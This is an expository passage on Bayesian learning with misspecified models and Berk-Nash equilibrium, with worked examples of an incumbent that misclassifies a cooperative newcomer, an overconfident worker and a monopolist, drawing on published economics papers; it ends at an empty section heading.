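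The agent never settles on one hypothesis, but it is usually nearly certain of one or the other. Yang and Zhu calculated how often the posterior falls between 1% and 99% when the two hypotheses are 40% and 60% heads but the coin is fair, so that on average the data favour neither. This happens in 27% of experiments with 1,000 tosses, 9% of those with 10,000 and under 1% of those with a million.

Ties work differently when the competing explanations make identical predictions. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a worker trying to explain her unsuccessful career. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances could be anything, or her ability and circumstances may both be at the exact levels where they cancel out. Both explanations fit equally well however much data she collects. But the first fixes only her ability, while the second fixes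 both, so many more combinations of ability and circumstances come close to the first. Her posterior therefore concentrates on the first explanation, and she blames herself. Jin's result requires a continuous range of hypotheses, so it could matter for incumbents that use neural networks, where many different settings can produce the same predictions, but it does not apply to a list with two types.

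### A newcomer that helps 60% of the time

If the newcomer in the running example helps in 60% of rounds, whatever the incumbent does, the incumbent eventually becomes certain that the newcomer is an adversary. On the logarithmic scale, the factors of 4.75 for help and 16 for harm become a gain of 1.558 and a loss of 2.773 for "ally", so it takes about 1.78 acts of help to offset one act of harm. The two types therefore fit equally well if the newcomer helps in about 64% of rounds (1.78 out of every 2.78). The incumbent eventually becomes certain that the newcomer is an ally if the rate of help is higher than this, and an adversary if it is lower.

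At 60%, the newcomer is just below the threshold. The divergences are:

- Ally: 0.6 · ln(0.60/0.95) + 0.4 · ln(0.40/0.05) = −0.276 + 0.832 = 0.556
- Adversary: 0.6 · ln(0.60/0.20) + 0.4 · ln(0.40/0.80) = 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.382

"Adversary" therefore gains an average of 0.174 nats (natural-log units) per round. If the incumbent starts from even odds and the newcomer helps in 30 of the first 50 rounds, the odds reach about 6,000 to 1 in favour of "adversary", a posterior probability of 99.98%.

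The adversary type has still predicted the newcomer's behaviour very badly. An adversary would have helped in about 10 of the 50 rounds, but the newcomer helped in 30. The true process makes this record about 200 million times as likely as the adversary type does. The posterior doesn't reflect this failure because the ally type makes the record 6,000 times less likely than the adversary type does.

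A more trusting prior would not prevent the mistake. If the incumbent began 99% sure that it was facing an ally, it would reach even odds after about 26 rounds at the average drift, and the drift would continue. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes the same pattern in finite parametric models, where more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally do not remove the effects of a wrong model.

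### An almost faultless ally

The evidence favours the adversary type over the ally type, even though the newcomer's rate of 60% is closer in percentage points to the ally's 95% than to the adversary's 20%. The ally type predicts harm in only one round in twenty, but harm happens in eight, and events to which a type assigns low probability count heavily against it. The same penalty counted against the passer type, and Jewson notes that it grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero.

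The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the designer expects an ally to be. The following table keeps the adversary's helping rate at 20%:

| Ally's helping rate | Each help multiplies the odds of "ally" by | Each harm divides them by | Helping rate at which the types tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 8 | 58% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 16 | 64% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 80 | 73% |
| 99.9% | 4.995 | 800 | 81% |

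Raising the ally's rate from 95% to 99.9% hardly changes how much an act of help counts in the newcomer's favour, but it makes an act of harm count 50 times as much against the newcomer. Under this stricter definition of an ally, the incumbent would eventually decide that a newcomer that helped in 80% of rounds was an adversary.

If the designer instead defines an ally as helping 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 50%, and the newcomer's 60% is above it. The ally's divergence is 0.105, while the adversary's is still 0.382. The newcomer behaves exactly as before, helping in 30 of 50 rounds, but the odds are now about a million to one in favour of "ally". That belief is also false, since the newcomer helps less often than this ally would, and the incumbent holds it even more confidently than it held the opposite belief.

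The threshold also depends on how the designer defines the adversary. If an ally helps in 95% of rounds and an adversary in only 5%, the threshold is 50%. If the designer worries about adversaries that win trust by helping half the time, it rises to 78%. An adversary type that sometimes helps can account for a good deal of cooperative behaviour, so it tends to fit any newcomer that is helpful but unreliable. The incumbent then treats the newcomer as hostile because the designer labelled that type an adversary.

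### The average run and the single run

The odds of 6,000 to 1 apply to a run in which the newcomer helps exactly as often as expected. Individual runs vary widely, because one round typically moves the log odds by much more than the average drift of 0.174. Starting from even odds, after 50 rounds the incumbent is more than 99% sure of "adversary" in 55% of runs, more than 99% sure of "ally" in 16%, and less sure than that either way in the remaining 29%. The incumbent still favours "ally" in about 11% of runs after 200 rounds, and in fewer than 1% after 1,000.

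Yang and Zhu found the same pattern with a fair coin and the hypotheses of 42% and 60% heads. The 42% hypothesis is less wrong and wins in the long run, but after 1,000 tosses the 60% hypothesis has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of experiments. The chance of such a result is above 1% for any number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) adds that, in larger models, some bad hypothesis is substantially more likely to come out ahead by chance if the model is wrong than if it is correct.

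Berk's theorem describes an incumbent's beliefs in the long run, but a short interaction may end long before those beliefs settle. Two incumbents with the same list of hypotheses and the same prior could each play 50 rounds with the same newcomer and become certain of opposite conclusions.

### Moods and slower learning

Real newcomers may not act independently from one round to the next. Suppose a newcomer has moods, so it helps with probability 80% after helping and 30% after harming. In the long run, it helps in 60% of rounds. Neither type on the incumbent's list has moods, so the average drift towards "adversary" is again 0.174 per round. Shalizi proves that beliefs concentrate in the same way, and at the same kind of exponential rate, for many processes with complicated dependence on the past. The main requirement is that each hypothesis's average log-likelihood loss per round converges.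 The hypotheses themselves may also involve such dependence.

Making the incumbent learn more slowly helps in some cases. Jewson reviews tempered updating, which raises each likelihood to a power w, usually below 1, so that the data count for less. With two types, this multiplies the drift by w without changing its direction. If w is one half, the odds after an average run of 50 rounds are 78 to 1 instead of 6,000 to 1, but they still favour "adversary" and keep growing.

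Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a different kind of caution. After each observation, their agent moves only part of the way from its old belief to the one given by Bayes' rule. The steps shrink over time, for example as 1/n after n observations, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning. They prove that the agent's predictions converge to the mixture of its hypotheses that is closest to the truth, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the closest single hypothesis. In the running example, a mixture of 53% "ally" and 47% "adversary" predicts help 60% of the time. The cautious incumbent would end up near that mixture and predict the newcomer's rate of help correctly, even though the newcomer is neither an "ally" nor an "adversary".

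## What changes when the agent's own conduct shapes the evidence?

A forward may pass more often to a midfielder who runs into space than to one who hangs back. The midfielder's beliefs about the forward determine where she goes, and where she goes affects what she sees him do. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) proposed a way to describe the steady states of this loop, extending Berk's theorem to agents whose actions help produce the evidence.

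### The two conditions

Suppose the forward passes on 70% of his touches when the midfielder runs and on 40% when she stays back. She still considers only two types, the passer (80%) and the dribbler (30%), and assumes that neither reacts to what she does. Running is worth the effort only if he then passes on more than 55% of his touches, so she runs when she thinks "passer" is the more likely type.

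If she always runs, she sees him pass 70% of the time. The KL divergence from this behaviour is 0.028 for the passer type and 0.339 for the dribbler type, so she becomes certain that he is a passer and keeps running. If she always hangs back, she sees him pass 40% of the time. The divergences are then 0.382 for the passer and 0.023 for the dribbler, so she becomes certain that he is a dribbler and keeps hanging back. Both beliefs are false, and each leads her to act in a way that produces more evidence for it.

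To state this generally, let σ(a) be the share of rounds in which an agent takes action a. Let p(y | a) be the true probability of outcome y after that action, and p_θ(y | a) the probability under type θ. The type's misfit for that action is the KL divergence

K(θ, a) = Σ p(y | a) · ln( p(y | a) / p_θ(y | a) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. If u(a, y) is the agent's payoff, then the action's expected payoff under type θ is

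U(a, θ) = Σ p_θ(y | a) · u(a, y).

The shares σ form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ, giving each type a probability μ(θ), that meets two conditions:

1. Optimality: every action with σ(a) > 0 has the highest possible value of Σ μ(θ) · U(a, θ), summed over types.
2. Best fit: every type with μ(θ) > 0 has the lowest possible value of Σ σ(a) · K(θ, a), summed over actions.

The second condition weights a type's errors by how often the agent takes each action, so errors about actions the agent never takes have no weight. "Always run" and "always hang back" both meet the two conditions, although only the first is the right choice given how the forward really behaves.

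### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

In both a self-confirming equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium, an agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs. A self-confirming equilibrium requires correct beliefs only about the outcomes of actions the agent takes, while a Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about the outcomes of actions it never takes. A midfielder with correct beliefs about every action would always run.

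Suppose the midfielder's list instead contains two other types. One is the forward as he really is, who passes 70% of the time when she runs and 40% when she hangs back. The other passes 40% of the time whatever she does. If she believes he is the second type and always hangs back, she predicts his behaviour perfectly and never learns that he would respond to a run. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, caused only by missing evidence. With her original list, by contrast, she expects him to pass 30% of the time when she hangs back but sees him pass 40% of the time.

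Esponda and Pouzo prove that every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming if the agent's list of types includes the true one. If all the best-fitting types also give the same predictions about the actions the agent does not take, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

A misspecified model can still lead to the right action. In one example, a person chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax, in which higher income is taxed at higher rates. If she thinks that tax is a fixed percentage of income, she learns her average tax rate and mistakes it for the rate on extra income. The rate on extra income is higher, so she works too hard. If she instead thinks that tax is a fixed sum plus a constant percentage of income, she learns the correct average rate on extra income and works the right amount. This second model is also wrong, because the tax schedule isn't a straight line, but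 the error doesn't affect her incentives.

In another example, an instructor misjudges how her feedback affects a student. She watches the student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so her feedback has no effect. But she does not allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If she praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, criticism seems to raise the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations, and praise seems to lower it by as much.

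She therefore starts to criticise some good performances too. Esponda and Pouzo assume that dishonest feedback lowers her payoff by a constant κ times the performance's distance from average. If κ is 2, she ends up criticising every performance less than about 0.88 standard deviations above average, or 81% of them. Because she now praises only excellent performances, the decline she sees after praise grows to 1.43 standard deviations.

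### The overconfident worker

Acting on what it learns can make an agent's beliefs less accurate. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) studied a person who is certain that his ability is higher than it is, and who learns about something else that affects his results, such as the return to effort.

Esponda and Pouzo give a simple version in which a worker chooses effort a and produces, on average, (α* + a) · θ*. Here α* is his true ability and θ* is the true return to effort. He believes that his ability is α, which is higher than α*, and never revises this belief. If he always chooses effort a, the return that best fits his output is

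θ = θ* · (α* + a) / (α + a).

This is always below θ*, because he has to explain why someone of his supposed ability produces so little.

Suppose the agent's true ability and the true return are both 1, but he thinks his ability is 2. His average output is (ability + effort) × return, and effort a costs him a²/2, so his best effort equals the return he believes in, and the true optimum is 1. He starts with the correct return and an effort of 1. He expects an output of (2 + 1) × 1 = 3 but produces only 2 on average, so he lowers his estimate of the return to 2/3. He then lowers his effort to 2/3, which reduces his average output to 1.667. This is still below the 1.778 he expected under his new estimate, so he lowers the estimate again, to 0.625.

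If he keeps each level of effort long enough for the new data to outweigh the old, the process ends when his effort equals the return it leads him to infer:

a = (1 + a) / (2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0.

The solution is about 0.618, which is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium with these figures. If his employer had fixed his effort at 1, his estimate would have settled at 0.667, which is closer to the truth. Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating.

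In equilibrium, the worker expects an average output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which is the average he produces. Heidhues and colleagues show that the random variation around this average also matches what he expects, so comparing the distribution of his output with the one he assumed would not reveal his mistake.

Underconfidence does less damage because the worker's response partly corrects the error. If he thinks his ability is 0.5, the best-fitting return at an effort of 1 is 1.333. But as he works harder, his ability accounts for a smaller share of his output, and his estimate ends up at 1.281.

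Heidhues and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a team member who blames his colleagues for disappointing results. He takes more control, which makes the results worse, and he blames his colleagues for that too. In one version of their model, output is his ability plus his colleagues' quality, minus a loss if his degree of control does not suit that quality. Suppose he overrates himself by Δ, and the loss is k times his error about his colleagues, with k below 1. To explain the poor results, he has to underrate his colleagues by an amount d that covers both his own shortfall and the loss from excessive control:

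d = Δ + k · d, or d = Δ / (1 − k).

If k is 0.5, he underrates his colleagues by twice as much as he overrates himself, and if k is 0.9, by ten times as much. His beliefs are therefore least accurate when choosing the wrong level of control does the most harm. If he underrates himself by Δ, he overrates them by only Δ/(1 + k), and the loss is always smaller than Δ.

The damage also depends on whether his two errors can cancel out. If output depends only on his effort and the team's total ability, he learns the correct total and chooses the right effort, though he still credits too much of the total to himself.

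### A monopolist who never settles on a price

The worker's effort settles down, but some agents keep changing what they do. Esponda and Pouzo discuss a monopolist who charges either 2 or 10 for a product that costs nothing to make. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns more on average, 68 against 20. The monopolist believes that average sales are α − β · price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. Matching the true averages would require an α of 42 and a β of 4, both outside those ranges.

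If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3. These values predict sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist raises the price. If it always charges 10, the best-fitting values predict sales of between 26.8 and 30 at the low price, for revenue of at least 53.6. This is more than the 20 it earns now, so it lowers the price. Neither price is an equilibrium by itself, because charging either one eventually persuades the monopolist to try the other.

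There is one equilibrium in which the monopolist, over the long run, charges 10 in 1 of every 36 periods and 2 in the rest. The best fit is then α = 40 and β = 10/3, and the monopolist expects a revenue of 66.67 from either price. Its true average revenue over all periods is also 66.67, but its true average at each price is different. The monopolist switches between prices as its estimates change, not at random.

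### When behaviour settles

If an agent's actions converge to a single action, that action must be a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Once the agent takes the same action in almost every round, evidence about its other actions becomes a negligible part of the record. Its beliefs then concentrate on the types that best fit the outcomes of that action. If the action were optimal under none of these beliefs, the agent would eventually switch. The monopolist's price can't converge, because neither price is optimal under the beliefs that repeatedly charging it would produce.

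The reverse does not hold, since an agent may never reach a given equilibrium. For agents with finitely many actions and outcomes, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is a uniformly strict Berk-Nash equilibrium, in work that Esponda and Pouzo review. An equilibrium action is uniformly strict if it is the only optimal action under every belief over the types that best fit its outcomes. An action is uniformly stable if an agent whose beliefs start close enough to those types will settle on it with a probability as near to one as desired. The result applies to agents that plan ahead as well as to myopic ones.

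With the midfielder's original list, hanging back is uniformly strict, because "dribbler" is the only best-fitting type and hanging back is the only optimal response to it. While she hangs back, the evidence tends to make her more certain that the forward is a dribbler, and she would need an unusual run of passes to change her mind. If she begins 99% sure, the chance that such a run ever occurs is below 7%. If she begins 99.9% sure, it is below 2%.

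Hanging back is not uniformly strict with the other list, which included the forward's true type. Both types on that list predict his behaviour equally well while she hangs back, but running is the better response to one of them. If she starts out believing he is probably that type, she runs and discovers that he passes more often. The original list doesn't include his true type, so she is likely to keep hanging back if she starts with any belief close to "dribbler".

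A second theorem shows that some agents can reach an equilibrium even if they start far from it, which stability alone does not guarantee. The theorem applies to agents who think that their own actions do not affect outcomes and who give every type on their list some prior probability. Such an agent has a positive chance of settling on any uniformly strict equilibrium, because a finite run of outcomes can always resemble the typical outcomes of some other action. The agent ignores which action came before each outcome, so it gives the misleading run as much weight as any other evidence.

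The theorem applies to both the midfielder and the incumbent in the running example, because each considers only two types of opponent or teammate, and neither type responds to what the agent does. Suppose the midfielder is running and is 99.9% sure that the forward is a passer. Six dribbles in a row would be enough to make her hang back, and the chance that any given six touches are all dribbles is about 1 in 1,400. Once she hung back, he would pass only 40% of the time, and she might never run again.

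Planning ahead does not necessarily help an agent correct false beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo show that if all the best-fitting types make the same predictions about what follows from the actions an agent takes, then even a patient agent in a steady state does what it believes is best for the current round. It expects its beliefs to stay the same, so it sees no value in experimenting. In other cases, a patient agent may keep seeing a benefit in experimenting and never settle down, even where a myopic agent would.

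These results also assume that no type rules out an outcome that can happen. Esponda and Pouzo give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent chooses between A and B, which succeed 25% and 75% of the time. Under the first type on its list, A never succeeds and B succeeds 75% of the time, while under the second, both succeed 25% of the time. Suppose A is the best choice under the first type and B under the second. A single success with A eliminates the first type for good, and the agent then chooses B forever, even though the first type predicts the results of B perfectly.

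### Behaviour that keeps changing

Even if an agent never settles on one action, the share of rounds in which it takes each action may converge. In 2021, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto developed a method for studying these shares. After t rounds, one more round can change a share by at most 1/(t + 1), so the shares change more slowly over time and chance variation averages out. The current shares determine which types fit best, and those types determine what the agent does next. The shares therefore drift towards the action that is optimal under the best-fitting types.

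If several types fit equally well or several actions are equally good, the drift could go in more than one direction. The rule is then a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions, rather than a differential equation. For the monopolist, the direction is clear except at the equilibrium. If it has charged 10 in fewer than 1 in 36 periods, its estimates make charging 10 the better choice, and if it has done so more often, they make charging 2 the better choice. The share of periods in which it charges 10 therefore converges to 1/36 from any starting point.

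If the midfielder has run in more than about 54% of rounds, "passer" fits the whole record better and the share of runs rises towards 100%. If she has run less often, the share falls towards zero. At exactly 54%, the two types fit the record equally well and there is another equilibrium, but any small deviation from it grows. Esponda and Pouzo note that this method cannot by itself rule out convergence to such an unstable point, though later work does so under additional conditions.

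When types fit the evidence equally well, an agent's beliefs may also keep swinging between them, as they did for the observer of the fair coin. The agent may then take different actions under different beliefs. For such cases, Esponda and Pouzo define a generalised Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each action may rest on a different best-fitting belief.

Following the drift can be difficult if there are many actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a simpler way to narrow down what an agent might do in the long run, which they call Berk-Nash rationalizability. The procedure starts with all the agent's actions and keeps only those that are optimal under some belief that best fits the evidence produced by some mixture of the available actions. It then repeats the test on the remaining actions until no more can be removed. With probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is among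 those that remain.

Whatever mixture of effort levels the worker tries, the best-fitting return lies between 0.5 and 1, so he will eventually keep his effort in that range. The best-fitting return must then lie between 0.6 and 0.667. Repeating the argument narrows the range to between 0.615 and 0.625, and further steps leave only 0.618, so his effort must converge to that value. Heidhues and colleagues used a similar argument for their own model. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) later proved convergence for a class of problems with continuous actions in which a single number can summarise the agent's beliefs. The same procedure rules out neither of the monopolist's prices, because each is optimal given the evidence the other produces.

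### Where false beliefs about a partner come in

Under the simpler definition for games in Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter, every player has correct beliefs about how often the others take each action. A player can still be wrong about the results of those actions, as when two overconfident partners misjudge the return to their joint effort. But no player can think that a forward who passes half the time passes only 30% of the time. Esponda and Pouzo justify this assumption by supposing that all actions are public and that each player keeps count of them.

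A model can allow for false beliefs about the partner by treating the partner's response rule as part of the environment. The midfielder's choice to run or hang back is the action, and the forward's pass or dribble is the outcome. The forward's rates of 70% and 40% are the true probabilities p(y | a), so the definition for a single agent applies. The newcomer in the running example also fits this form, because it responds after seeing whether the incumbent has engaged or guarded. The drawback is that the model gives the partner a fixed rule but no beliefs or aims of its own.

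The general formulation from 2016 keeps the partner as a player. A player's list can contain hypotheses about the other players' strategies, and it is misspecified if it omits the strategy they actually follow. Each player must meet both equilibrium conditions with its own list. Whether a list contains the truth can depend on the equilibrium, because the truth about a partner includes what the partner chooses to do. The players choose at the same time, perhaps after receiving private signals, so a partner cannot react to an action within the same round.

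Both approaches assume that the partner responds the same way in every round, whatever happened before. A partner who returns last round's favour does not fit this assumption. For such cases, Esponda and Pouzo developed a version in 2021 based on Markov decision processes, in which an action affects both the present outcome and the next round's starting state. The state could record, for example, whether the midfielder ran on the forward's previous touch. An equilibrium then specifies how often each combination of state and action occurs, and the best-fit condition weights a type's errors by those frequencies. The agent also has to consider how its action will change the next state.

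Suppose the forward passes on 70% of his touches if the midfielder ran on the previous touch and on 40% if she did not. A midfielder who understood this would count the higher chance of a pass on the next touch as a benefit of running. If none of the types of forward she considers possible reacts to her past runs, she sees no such benefit, even if she plans many rounds ahead.

Each of two partners may also try to influence what the other learns. To do this well, the first would need a view of how the second learns and of what the second believes about how the first learns, and vice versa. This leads to the same kind of regress that Harsanyi faced. Esponda and Pouzo note that Nash and Berk-Nash equilibrium avoid it by assuming that players respond to others' observed play and do not try to steer them.

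### Small errors with large effects

A small error does the worker little harm, because his effort approaches the optimum as his view of his ability approaches the truth. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) give an example in which even a tiny error prevents an agent from learning. The agent wants to find out whether her ability is low or high. She chooses how much effort to put into a test, and her chance of success is her effort times her ability, plus a base rate that she slightly underestimates.

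Suppose low ability is 0.2, high ability is 0.6, and her ability is low. The true base rate is 31%, but she thinks it is 30%. With an effort of 1, she succeeds 51% of the time, close to the 50% she would expect with low ability and far from the 90% she would expect with high ability. But as she becomes more certain, testing herself is worth less to her, and she reduces her effort. With an effort of 0.02, she succeeds 31.4% of the time. She would expect 30.4% with low ability and 31.2% with high ability, so the evidence now favours high ability.

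As she nears certainty that her ability is low, the evidence therefore turns against that belief, whereas it continues to support a belief in high ability as her effort falls. With a smaller error about the base rate, the evidence would still change direction, but only after her effort had fallen further. Frick and her colleagues show that when there are several possible levels of ability, she always ends up believing in the highest one. In this example, certainty of either low or high ability is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, since the two fit equally well once her effort is zero. To tell which one she will reach, Frick and her colleagues compare how well the levels fit while she is still slightly uncertain.

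Small errors can also have large effects when players misjudge each other's beliefs. In *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*, Murooka and Yamamoto (2023) consider two players in an environment whose quality depends on their production and on an unknown state. One player is slightly too optimistic about quality. If both know about this optimism, and each knows that the other knows, and so on, they still learn the state approximately correctly. If each is unaware that the other views quality differently, even vanishingly small optimism leads to completely incorrect beliefs about the state.

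Suppose, as a simplified case, that production harms the environment and that both players produce more when they believe the state is good. The optimist finds that environmental quality is worse than expected, concludes that the state is worse than it is, and produces less. The other player does not see this reduction, so when she finds that quality is better than expected, she concludes that the state is better than it is and produces more. This lowers quality, which leads the optimist to think even less of the state and cut production again. If production responds strongly enough to beliefs, the gap between their beliefs keeps growing, however small the original error was.

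Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, extend the result to interpersonal projection, the tendency to overestimate how much others share one's views. Even when this bias is arbitrarily small, the probability that the players' beliefs stay close to the true state can be zero. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo describe, the players observe a shared outcome but not each other's actions. Each infers the other's action by assuming that they hold the same beliefs, and never sees an action that would contradict that assumption.

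## When is a cooperative newcomer permanently classed as an adversary?

An incumbent can permanently mistake a cooperative newcomer for an adversary in two ways. First, the newcomer may be worth engaging but too unreliable to resemble an ally, in which case the incumbent misclassifies it whatever the incumbent does. Second, the newcomer may cooperate mainly with those who cooperate with it, so an incumbent that starts guarding against it keeps seeing behaviour that seems to justify guarding. Both cases rest on published theorems, but the newcomers and their figures are invented and continue the running example.

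### The steady newcomer

Suppose a newcomer helps in a fixed share of rounds, whether the incumbent engages or guards. Engaging is the better choice if the newcomer helps more than half the time, but the evidence favours "adversary" at any helping rate below about 64%. If the newcomer helps in between 50% and 64% of rounds, the incumbent should engage but eventually becomes certain that it faces an adversary. Berk's theorem implies that this happens with probability one from any prior that gives both types some weight.

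Suppose an incumbent starts out 90% sure that a newcomer is an "ally", and the newcomer helps in 60% of rounds. The log odds of "ally" fall by an average of 0.174 a round, so after about 15 rounds the incumbent's belief drops below the 40% it needs to engage. In that time the newcomer typically helps nine times and harms six times, for a total gain of 3. The incumbent then stops engaging because it expects a loss, although it has been gaining 0.2 a round. The loss it expects is tiny at first and approaches 0.6 a round as it becomes certain of "adversary". It uses its record of gains only to decide which of its two types fits better.

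Engaging more often would not change the incumbent's mind, because this newcomer behaves the same way in every round. Guarding is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium. The mistake lowers the incumbent's payoff by at most 0.28 a round, and the loss is largest when the newcomer cooperates just under 64% of the time.

### The conditional newcomer

Now suppose the newcomer helps in 85% of rounds when the incumbent engages and in 30% when the incumbent guards. The newcomer might be returning favours, or protecting itself from a partner that seems hostile. The incumbent considers only two types of newcomer, and neither type reacts to what the incumbent does, so it treats every round as evidence about a single rate of help.

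Each act of help adds 1.558 to the log odds of "ally", and each act of harm subtracts 2.773. The average change per round is therefore:

- If the incumbent engages: 0.85 × 1.558 − 0.15 × 2.773 = +0.91
- If the incumbent guards: 0.30 × 1.558 − 0.70 × 2.773 = −1.47

For an incumbent that always engages, the KL divergence is 0.07 for the ally type and 0.98 for the adversary type. For an incumbent that always guards, it is 1.50 for the ally type and 0.03 for the adversary type. Engaging therefore produces evidence for the ally type, guarding produces evidence for the adversary type, and each action is the only optimal response to the type it supports. Always engaging and always guarding are both uniformly strict Berk-Nash equilibria, so an incumbent whose beliefs start close enough to either one will probably stay there.

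The incumbent can also reach either equilibrium from any prior that gives both types some weight, because it ignores the effect of its own actions. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, call this mistake causation neglect. In the example, a short run of luck is enough to switch the incumbent between engaging and guarding. If it is 99% sure the newcomer is an ally, two harms in a row will make it guard, and this has about a 2% chance of happening in any two engaged rounds. If it is 99% sure the newcomer is an adversary, three acts of help in a row will make it engage, and this has about a 3% chance of happening in any three guarded rounds.

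The closest published example comes from the same paper. In each period a seller produces one or two units, and a competitor sees this choice and then also produces one or two. The competitor produces two with probability 2/3 if the seller produces one, but only 1/3 if the seller produces two. The seller wrongly thinks that the competitor chooses without seeing its output. The seller's profit is its own output multiplied by 4.5 minus the total output, so producing two units earns 2.33 on average and producing one earns 1.83. But a seller that always produces one unit sees the competitor produce two most of the time. It expects this to continue whatever it does, so it calculates that producing two would earn only 1.67 and never tries it.

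With the incumbent's list, the long-run outcome for any newcomer of this kind depends on whether each of its two helping rates is above or below 64%:

| Helps when engaged | Helps when guarded against | What the incumbent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Above 64% | Above 64% | Always engages |
| Above 64% | Below 64% | Settles on engaging or guarding, depending on chance and its prior |
| Below 64% | Below 64% | Always guards |
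| Below 64% | Above 64% | Keeps switching between the two |

The incumbent can permanently and mistakenly distrust a newcomer only if the newcomer helps more than 50% of the time when engaged and less than 64% of the time when guarded against. If the newcomer also helps less than 64% of the time when engaged, the incumbent is certain to end up distrusting it. If it helps more often than that when engaged, the outcome depends on how the early rounds go.

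### The tipping point

If an incumbent with a long record has engaged in about 62% of rounds, the two types fit the conditional newcomer equally well. The gains from engaged rounds then cancel the losses from guarded ones, since 0.62 × 0.91 ≈ 0.38 × 1.47. At this share, the newcomer helps in 64% of all rounds, which is the rate at which the types tie.

Engaging 62% of the time is a third Berk-Nash equilibrium. The supporting belief assigns exactly 40% probability to "ally", which makes engaging and guarding equally attractive.

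The incumbent will not stay at this equilibrium. When its belief is above 40%, it engages and the evidence tends to raise the belief further, while below 40% it guards and the evidence tends to lower it further. Because the log odds drift away from the threshold on both sides, the probability of settling at 62% is zero. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) has a similar result for a society learning about productivity, whose beliefs have a positive chance of converging to each stable equilibrium and no chance of converging to an unstable one.

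### How one early harm can decide the outcome

Suppose the incumbent starts out 90% sure that the conditional newcomer is an ally. It engages in the first round, and the newcomer harms it, which happens 15% of the time. The odds that the newcomer is an ally fall from 9:1 to 9:16, or a probability of 36%. Engaging now seems to be worth 1.5 × 0.36 − 0.6 = −0.06, so the incumbent guards.

By guarding, the incumbent lowers the chance that the newcomer helps in the second round from 85% to 30%. If the newcomer helps anyway, the incumbent's belief that it is an "ally" rises to 73%, and the incumbent engages again. If the newcomer harms, the belief falls to 3.4%, and the newcomer would then have to help twice in a row to bring it straight back above 40%. Once the belief falls to 1%, the incumbent has at most about a 5% chance of ever engaging again. At 0.1%, the chance is about 1%.

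We can calculate how often this happens by following the probabilities of help and harm round by round. An incumbent that starts 90% sure of "ally" ends up guarding forever in about one run in seven, compared with about 29% of runs if it starts from even odds and 4% if it starts 99% sure. A more trusting prior therefore makes the mistake less likely, whereas with the steady newcomer it only delays it.

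Each round that the incumbent guards, it forgoes the 0.70 that engaging would earn on average. Once it is certain that the newcomer is an adversary, it believes that guarding saves it 0.60.

### Three kinds of error

The incumbent can be wrong about how to classify the newcomer, how the newcomer behaves given the incumbent's current conduct, or how it would behave if the incumbent acted differently. These errors don't always occur together, and some are more harmful than others.

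A wrong label can be harmless. If a newcomer helps in 45% of rounds whatever the incumbent does, the incumbent will call it an adversary although it helps more than twice as often as the adversary type, but guarding is still the right response. Calling the conditional newcomer an ally is also wrong, since an ally would keep helping an incumbent that guarded, but with that label the incumbent engages and earns 0.70 a round.

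The other two errors concern predictions. The following table compares them for incumbents that have settled on guarding:

| | Steady newcomer (60%) | Conditional newcomer (85% / 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Help expected while guarding | 20% | 20% |
| Actual help while guarding | 60% | 30% |
| Help expected if it engaged | 20% | 20% |
| Actual help if it engaged | 60% | 85% |
| Log-likelihood lost per guarded round | 0.382 | 0.028 |
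| Payoff forgone per guarded round | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Misclassifying the conditional newcomer is the more harmful mistake, but it leaves much less evidence. In 100 guarded rounds, the incumbent expects an adversary to help about 20 times. The steady newcomer helps about 60 times, which would be extremely unlikely for an adversary, while the conditional newcomer helps about 30 times, which would be unusual but not extraordinary. The incumbent is most wrong about how the conditional newcomer behaves in engaged rounds, and it no longer plays any of those.

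Correcting the visible error does not correct the one that keeps the incumbent guarding. Suppose the designer replaces the adversary type with one that helps in 30% of rounds whatever the incumbent does. While it guards, the incumbent now predicts the newcomer's behaviour perfectly. It still expects to lose 0.40 a round by engaging, so it continues to guard. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, because nothing in the guarded rounds could reveal the error.

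In *Which Misspecifications Persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) find a similar difference when agents can switch to other models. A self-confirming equilibrium survives every such switch, because no other model explains the observed data better. An equilibrium that relies on false beliefs about the consequences of agents' current actions is more vulnerable.

An incumbent can also keep its list of hypotheses when its observations don't match its predictions. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, study an agent with exactly two hypotheses, both false. They answer the objection that the agent would notice something was wrong by pointing out that every sequence of observations has positive probability under the agent's model, so a Bayesian need never reject it. They add that their results can also be read as predictions of what happens before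 a less strictly Bayesian agent tests its model and gives it up.

### What makes the mistake permanent

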